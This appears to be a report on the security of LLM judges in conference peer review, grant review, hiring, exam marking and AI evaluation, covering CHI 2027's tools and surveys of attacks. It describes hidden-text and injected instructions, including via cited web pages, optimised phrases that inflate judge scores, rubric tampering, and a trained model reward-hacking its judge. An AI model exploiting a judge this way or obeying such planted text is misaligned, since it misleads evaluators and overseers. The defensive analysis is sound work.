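### Eight jobs and three threats

The table starts with tasks that are easy to verify and have little effect on the outcome, and ends with the final decision. A casual attacker pastes in a known trick, while an adaptive one tests drafts on a similar judge model. The verdicts assume that the organisers clean the files and choose a recent, resistant model. Verdicts marked "inferred" rest on reasoning rather than a direct test.

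| Job | No attacker | Casual attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking format and references | Yes. Anyone can look up a reference. | Yes. Ordinary code can do much of it (inferred). | Yes, with spot checks. A fake reference is still easy to expose (inferred). |
| Locating an error a person can confirm | Yes. AAAI's system found 64% of planted errors. | Yes, if silence counts for nothing. Hidden text made older models miss more flaws. | Yes, on the same condition (inferred). |
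| Feedback on a draft review | Yes. In ICLR's trial, readers found the revised reviews more informative. | Yes. The tool need not read the paper (inferred). | Yes against authors, but a lazy reviewer could tune a draft to satisfy the tool (inferred). |
| Summarising a paper | For orientation only. Omissions are hard to notice (inferred). | For orientation only, from cleaned text (inferred). | Never instead of reading. Authors can tune the framing (inferred). |
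| Advisory review | Yes. Its criticisms can match good human ones. | Yes. A well-known command barely moved GPT-5.4's scores. | Only after reviewers have submitted their own scores. Rewriting can add a point or more. |
| Rejecting at the door | Flagging only. Nobody else would read a wrongly rejected paper (inferred). | Flagging only. A trick that works gains a full review, not acceptance (inferred). | Flagging only. Expect tuned papers to get through (inferred). |
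| Scoring | Trials of ranking only. One model update changed about half the verdicts. | Not alone. Some models give high marks on request. | No. Rewriting raises scores without breaking a rule. |
| Final decision | No. A model can't answer for a mistake (inferred). | No, for the same reason, and scores can be moved. | No. The attacker would need to fool only one judge. |

Feedback on draft reviews is unusual because organisers can keep the author's text out of what the model reads. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a tool that checks reviewers' comments for qualities such as specificity and verifiability. For the May 2026 round, the tool also checked for 10 of the 17 weak objections that the reviewer guidelines warn against, including "This method is too simple" and demands for one more experiment. Its makers tested it on 700 human-annotated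 comments and found the results promising. Reviewers can ignore feedback they disagree with, and they still judge the paper themselves. However, a tool like this can't show that a review is sound, because a specific and polite comment can still be wrong.

A summary can strongly influence the decision on a paper, even though summarising looks like a harmless task. If a study lacks a control group and the summary doesn't mention this, an editor who reads only the summary will not know. An author also has more influence over a summary than over an error report, because a summary is supposed to repeat what the paper says about itself. Organisers can reduce the risk by linking each statement in the summary to a passage in the paper. Readers can then check those statements, but the links won't show them what the summary omits.

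When a model rejects papers before review, its mistakes are hard to detect. Authors may complain about an undeserved rejection, but the organisers have no reviews with which to judge the complaint. They could estimate the error rate by sending a random sample of the papers marked for rejection to full review, without telling the reviewers that the model had marked them. If none of 200 such papers earned acceptance, the true error rate among papers marked for rejection would probably be below 1.5%.

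Scoring is unreliable even without an attacker. *All Accept, No Reject* (Verma and Landrum, 2026) gives fuller results for the test in which GPT-5 accepted nearly two thirds of 137 papers. The acceptance rates of GPT-5 and o3 were close to the human benchmark of about 67%, which presumably reflects reviewers' recommendations and not the final decisions. Other OpenAI models accepted more than 98%. All of these models have stronger successors, but a conference that chose its model carelessly could have ended up with one that rejected almost no papers.

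### The tools at CHI 2027

*AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail which jobs CHI, the human-computer interaction conference, gives to software. The organisers state that no AI system decides whether to accept or reject a paper, and they sum up their principle as "assistance is not authority". They also concede that promising a "human in the loop" isn't enough unless everyone knows what the software produces, who sees it and what happens when a person disagrees with it.

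The next table combines their account with CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process*, the conference's guide for authors. An associate chair manages individual papers, and a subcommunity chair oversees a group of associate chairs.

| Tool | What it does | What it may not do | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Checks that authors have named reviewers with valid researcher IDs and described the paper's topic and methods | Reject a paper. Authors get a short period to fix problems | Papers chairs |
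| Matching | Helps match papers to associate chairs and suggests three reviewers for each paper | Impose a reviewer | The associate chair, who may choose other people |
| Desk-reject support | Flags papers that may break basic rules, such as those that reveal the authors' names | Reject a paper | Associate and subcommunity chairs, who check each flag |
| Rubric report | Assesses originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity | Reject a paper. CHI lists it as not used in 2027 | The associate chair, with a subcommunity chair and a papers chair confirming any rejection |

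The completeness check is the safest of these tools, because authors see its report and can correct both their own mistakes and the software's. Colluding authors could exploit the matching tool, even though it seems just as administrative. Authors name the people in the pool of suggested reviewers, because they must supply four reviews for each submission. They also choose the descriptors that the software compares with reviewers' expertise, so friends could pick descriptors that make them likely to review one another. The associate chair can choose somebody else, but this is a safeguard only if the chair looks beyond the three suggestions.

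Desk-reject support covers faults that vary in how easily a person can check them. An author's name on the first page is obvious once the software points to it, but judging whether a paper lacks context in the field's literature takes some expertise. Cox and colleagues report that in testing, the tool noticed problems that people had missed. Similarly, they note that outside CHI, the company GPTZero found apparently nonexistent references in NeurIPS and ICLR papers that had passed human review. They conclude only that people and software fail in different ways.

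The rubric report came closest to judging the science. CHI had introduced "assisted desk rejects" a year earlier, when chairs applied the criteria themselves. A paper could fail for a grossly inadequate literature review, too little detail about its methods, too little data, or a contribution much too small for its length (CHI 2026, 2025). For 2027, CHI planned to have software assess each paper against a rubric. If the assessment suggested rejection, an associate chair would read it with the paper and decide. Two more senior people would have to confirm a rejection, and the authors would get written feedback.

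Some researchers were uneasy about this plan. Crichton (2026) expressed surprise on social media that chairs would read AI-generated summaries to reject 40–50% of submissions. With CHI 2026's 6,730 submissions, that would be roughly 2,700 to 3,400 papers. If 5% of those rejections were mistakes, about 135 to 170 good papers would never reach a reviewer. Echtler (2026) asked CHI to publish the rubric or prompt and name the model. Both wrote on 27 August, and two days later Cox and colleagues listed the report as not used in CHI 2027's peer review, though the undated guide for authors still described it as part of the process. The timing alone doesn't show that the criticism caused the change.

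CHI's plan defended soundly against dishonest authors. An author who fooled the software would have gained only a full review by three outside experts, and CHI specified that the software's ratings would not affect the final outcome. The plan protected honest authors less, because the associate chair would have seen the software's assessment while forming an opinion. The human check would have been more independent if the chair had given an opinion before seeing the assessment.

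CHI could meet most of Echtler's request by naming the model and publishing the rubric immediately. It could release the exact prompt only after the decisions, which would prevent attackers from testing attacks on it that year but still let outsiders test it on papers whose outcomes they already know.

All these safeguards depend on people having time to use them. *Insights Into the Program Committee* (Grootjen and Matviienko, 2026) reports that CHI 2027 has 642 associate chairs, down from 1,109 the year before, mainly because a new process assigns one associate chair, rather than two, to each paper in full review. Each associate chair handles about 15 papers. Supervision is closer, with 11.3 associate chairs per subcommunity chair instead of 20.2, but if a paper's only associate chair accepts a bad suggestion from the software, no second associate chair can object.

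*Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces clearer limits on AI help in reviewing for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The conference is also expanding human oversight by adding senior area chairs in the same year.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Porsdam Mann and colleagues want a decision map to guide organisers. It would link each aim of peer review, and the way reviewing currently fails to achieve it, to a specific use of LLMs. It would then list the main objections to that use, the safeguards that might address them and the criteria for judging whether the use worked.

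Their evidence on finding reviewers could supply one entry in such a map. Journals aim to publish promptly, but people increasingly decline to review. At five Elsevier journals, people accepted 43.6% of invitations in 2010 but only 30.9% in 2017. An LLM could suggest candidates, and one study reported that this cut the time needed to identify reviewers by 73%. The model might keep suggesting the same well-known people, so an editor should make the choice and track who gets invited. Success would mean that authors get decisions sooner, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues say nobody has yet established.

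The map's main strength is that each use of an LLM must be justified separately. Good results in finding reviewers would not count as evidence for letting a model score papers. But the map treats gaming as one objection among several, even though the right safeguard for a task can depend on the attacker.

*How Should We Responsibly Adopt LLMs in the Peer Review Process?* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the language-processing conference EACL, proposes a simpler division. LLMs would check whether results can be reproduced, whether references support the claims they are cited for, and whether a paper needs an ethics review. People would judge novelty, significance and scientific contribution. The aim is partly to do work that overloaded reviewers now skip, so the change would improve checking more than it would save time.

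Their reproducibility check would take place after desk rejection and before the organisers assign reviewers:

1. An LLM agent inspects any code the authors supplied and tries to run it.
2. It also writes its own version of the method, using only the description in the paper.
3. It runs both versions and compares the results with those in the paper.
4. It gives reviewers a report that includes any guesses it had to make because the paper omitted details.

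Having an agent write its own version of a paper's code is a useful defence against fraud, because dishonest authors could supply code that prints the numbers in their tables. It also produces evidence that a reviewer can check by rerunning the agent's code. But a failed attempt may be due to the agent's limitations rather than the paper's, so it should lead to a question for the authors, not a rejection. Running submitted code also creates ordinary security risks, and organisers would have to isolate it from other submissions and the internet.

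Checking references opens another route for attack, because the agent has to read the cited documents and an author may control some of them. An author could hide an instruction on a personal web page and cite that page, so that the submitted PDF contains no hidden instruction. Organisers should therefore clean retrieved documents as carefully as submissions.

*The role of LLMs in academic reviewing*, an article from SIGOPS, a computing society's operating systems group, similarly divides reviewing into objective and subjective parts. LLMs would help check proofs and compare claims with code, and people would decide whether the idea is new and interesting. The article also suggests having AI agents do much of the testing of software that accompanies papers, which student and postdoc volunteers do now. It recommends privately hosted models and a record of every prompt.

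The division is helpful, but an objective question can still have an answer that is hard to verify. For example, whether a proof is correct is not a matter of taste, but a reviewer who is told that it contains no errors can confirm this only by checking the whole proof again. It is safer to divide outputs by whether a person can check them quickly.

If authors write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, and persuasive wording cannot make an invalid step pass. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Reviewers can then concentrate on a few definitions and on whether the result matters.

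### Grants, hiring and exams

Other high-integrity evaluations give attackers different opportunities. The table compares them in broad terms, and practice varies between organisations.

| Task | What a cheat gains | Number of tries | Appeal | Human backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | A publication | Several venues a year | A response to reviewers, then another venue | Reviewers and chairs |
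| Grant review | Money for staff and equipment | A few rounds a year | Usually a revised application | A panel |
| Hiring | A job | Dozens of employers | Rarely any | Interviews, for those who get one |
| Exam marking | A grade or qualification | One or a few sittings | Often a re-mark | Second markers, usually for a sample |

Grant review is probably harder to secure than peer review. A proposal describes planned work, so it contains fewer results and proofs to check, and the verdict depends more on how convincingly the applicants present their plans. Being fooled also does more damage, because one decision may commit a funder to years of support. Applicants can submit only a few times, but they can test drafts privately between rounds. And because funders usually keep proposals confidential, outsiders can't search them for hidden text as they can with public papers.

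Confidentiality also limits which tools reviewers may use, and the NIH's 2023 rule bans LLMs from its grant reviews. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that funders are starting to issue policies on using LLMs to write and review proposals. A funder could reasonably let an LLM check eligibility, page limits and budget arithmetic, where applicants can correct a mistake. The case for letting an LLM do the scoring is weaker for proposals than for papers.

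In hiring, wrongful rejections are harder to catch than undeserved interviews. If an applicant gets an undeserved interview by hiding a line in their CV, a competent interviewer has a good chance of noticing. The interview takes about an hour, though the applicant may also have taken a better candidate's place. If the model wrongly screens somebody out, the employer never meets them and gets no sign of the mistake. An employer could let an LLM suggest extra candidates for a person to consider, but should not let it reject applicants that no person has reviewed.

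Applicants also get many tries. Someone who sends the same CV to 50 employers learns little from each reply, since most rejections come without reasons. But if many of those employers buy the same screening software, one trick could work on all of them. Employers can limit this by having candidates do a short piece of work under supervision, which is harder to prepare in advance by testing answers on a private copy of the software.

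Exam marking has advantages that peer review lacks. Examiners write a marking scheme in advance, and they can compare the model with experienced markers on hundreds of answers to the same question before trusting it. Supervised candidates can't use a chatbot to test and revise their answers, but they can still memorise a phrase that tricks the model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on LLM judges, describes a study in which phrases as short as four words made several older models give top marks to any text. It names academic grading as one of the settings where this would matter most.

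Tests with reference answers are not automatically safe either. Al Masoud and colleagues cover other research in which LLM judges checked responses against the correct answer. The judges marked up to 80–90% of responses correct even when each contained only a punctuation mark or an empty opening phrase. The researchers reduced this rate to nearly zero by training specialised judges on such examples. An exam board could also use ordinary code to check numerical or multiple-choice answers and reserve the model for essays.

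Appeals provide less security than they seem to, in exams and elsewhere. Candidates whose marks are too high have no reason to appeal, so appeals correct some honest errors but almost never expose a successful attack. An exam board needs to re-mark a random sample of high-scoring answers by hand to find those attacks.

### LLM judges that score AI systems

AI developers use LLM judges to rank models, to filter unsafe output and to provide the rewards that shape a model during training. Some people have a motive to cheat, since a high ranking attracts customers, but a judge can also be exploited without anyone intending it. Training adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward, so the model may learn to exploit a weakness in the judge. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a model that ended up producing little more than an empty opening phrase during training, because the judge kept rewarding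 it.

Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their survey and reviewed 45 in detail. One of the largest tests they cover, RobustJudge, compared 15 attacks and 7 defences across 12 models. Changing only the judge's prompt template shifted its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. This complicates the advice to change a judge's instructions each round so that attackers can't practise against them. A new prompt may be much less robust than the old one, so organisers would have to repeat their security tests after every change.

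RobustJudge also found that judges were easier to manipulate on language tasks such as translation than on mathematics and logic, where a wrong answer is harder to disguise. This suggests that a judge's good record on maths problems does not reliably predict how it would handle the introduction of a paper. A commercial judge run by Alibaba withstood conventional attacks, but optimised text combined with a long irrelevant ending raised its average subscores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

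Asking a judge to compare two texts is safer than asking it for a score, according to another study in the survey. A phrase that generally inflates scores gives less advantage in a direct comparison. A conference could have its judge compare pairs of papers, but ICML's 24,661 submissions form about 304 million possible pairs, so a conference of that size would have to use a sample. Comparisons are still not secure. Text written by an optimisation program made judges choose the attacker's answer 89–99% of the time, even though the program had no access to the competing answers.

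In another study, using a committee of different models helped more than any single defence. Attacks succeeded 50–68% of the time against open models and 27–44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but as little as 10–19% of the time against committees of seven. These models are old and newer ones may do much better, but even a 10% success rate would be too high for a judge that decides alone.

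The survey also shows that the criteria themselves need protection. In one experiment, small changes to a judge's written rubric reduced its accuracy on questions about harmful content by up to 27.9%, though it still did well on standard validation tests. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics as better than the originals. An insider at a conference could do the same to a reviewing rubric, which is a good reason to record every change and have several people approve it.

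*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges that safety researchers use to decide whether an attack on an AI model succeeded. The researchers gave four models 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, either directly or using one of four attack methods. An automated judge flagged the responses that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 flagged responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Only 1,437 scored 3 or more, the threshold for counting a response as harmful.

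The researchers next tested four specialised safety judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because they made the same mistakes. When all the other judges got a response wrong, the remaining judge usually did too. For several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human ratings.

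These results are weaker evidence against LLM judges in general than the title suggests. People rated only responses that another judge had flagged, so the test left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would classify correctly. They assessed whether a model was willing to comply, not whether its instructions would work. The test also included no frontier models as judges. The study is strong evidence that specialised judges fail on difficult cases, but it doesn't show that they are useless on ordinary ones.

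The study also shows that with repeated attempts, a judge's errors can be counted as successful attacks. One attack method generates up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response as harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless responses, independently, 300 tries would produce at least one false success 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The study corrected for this by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. On one model, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

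Authors who generate hundreds of drafts and keep the highest-scoring one do something similar. They select partly for quality and partly for the judge's mistakes, even if they don't intend to cheat. Organisers should therefore expect a judge to be less accurate on heavily tuned papers than on the older papers they used to test it.

For safety research, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request before concluding that an attack worked. It also offers a benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handled most accurately, which raised their average accuracy to 70%. This makes comparisons between attacks more trustworthy, but it leaves out the requests whose harmful answers are hardest to recognise. Researchers still need people to read the responses to those requests.
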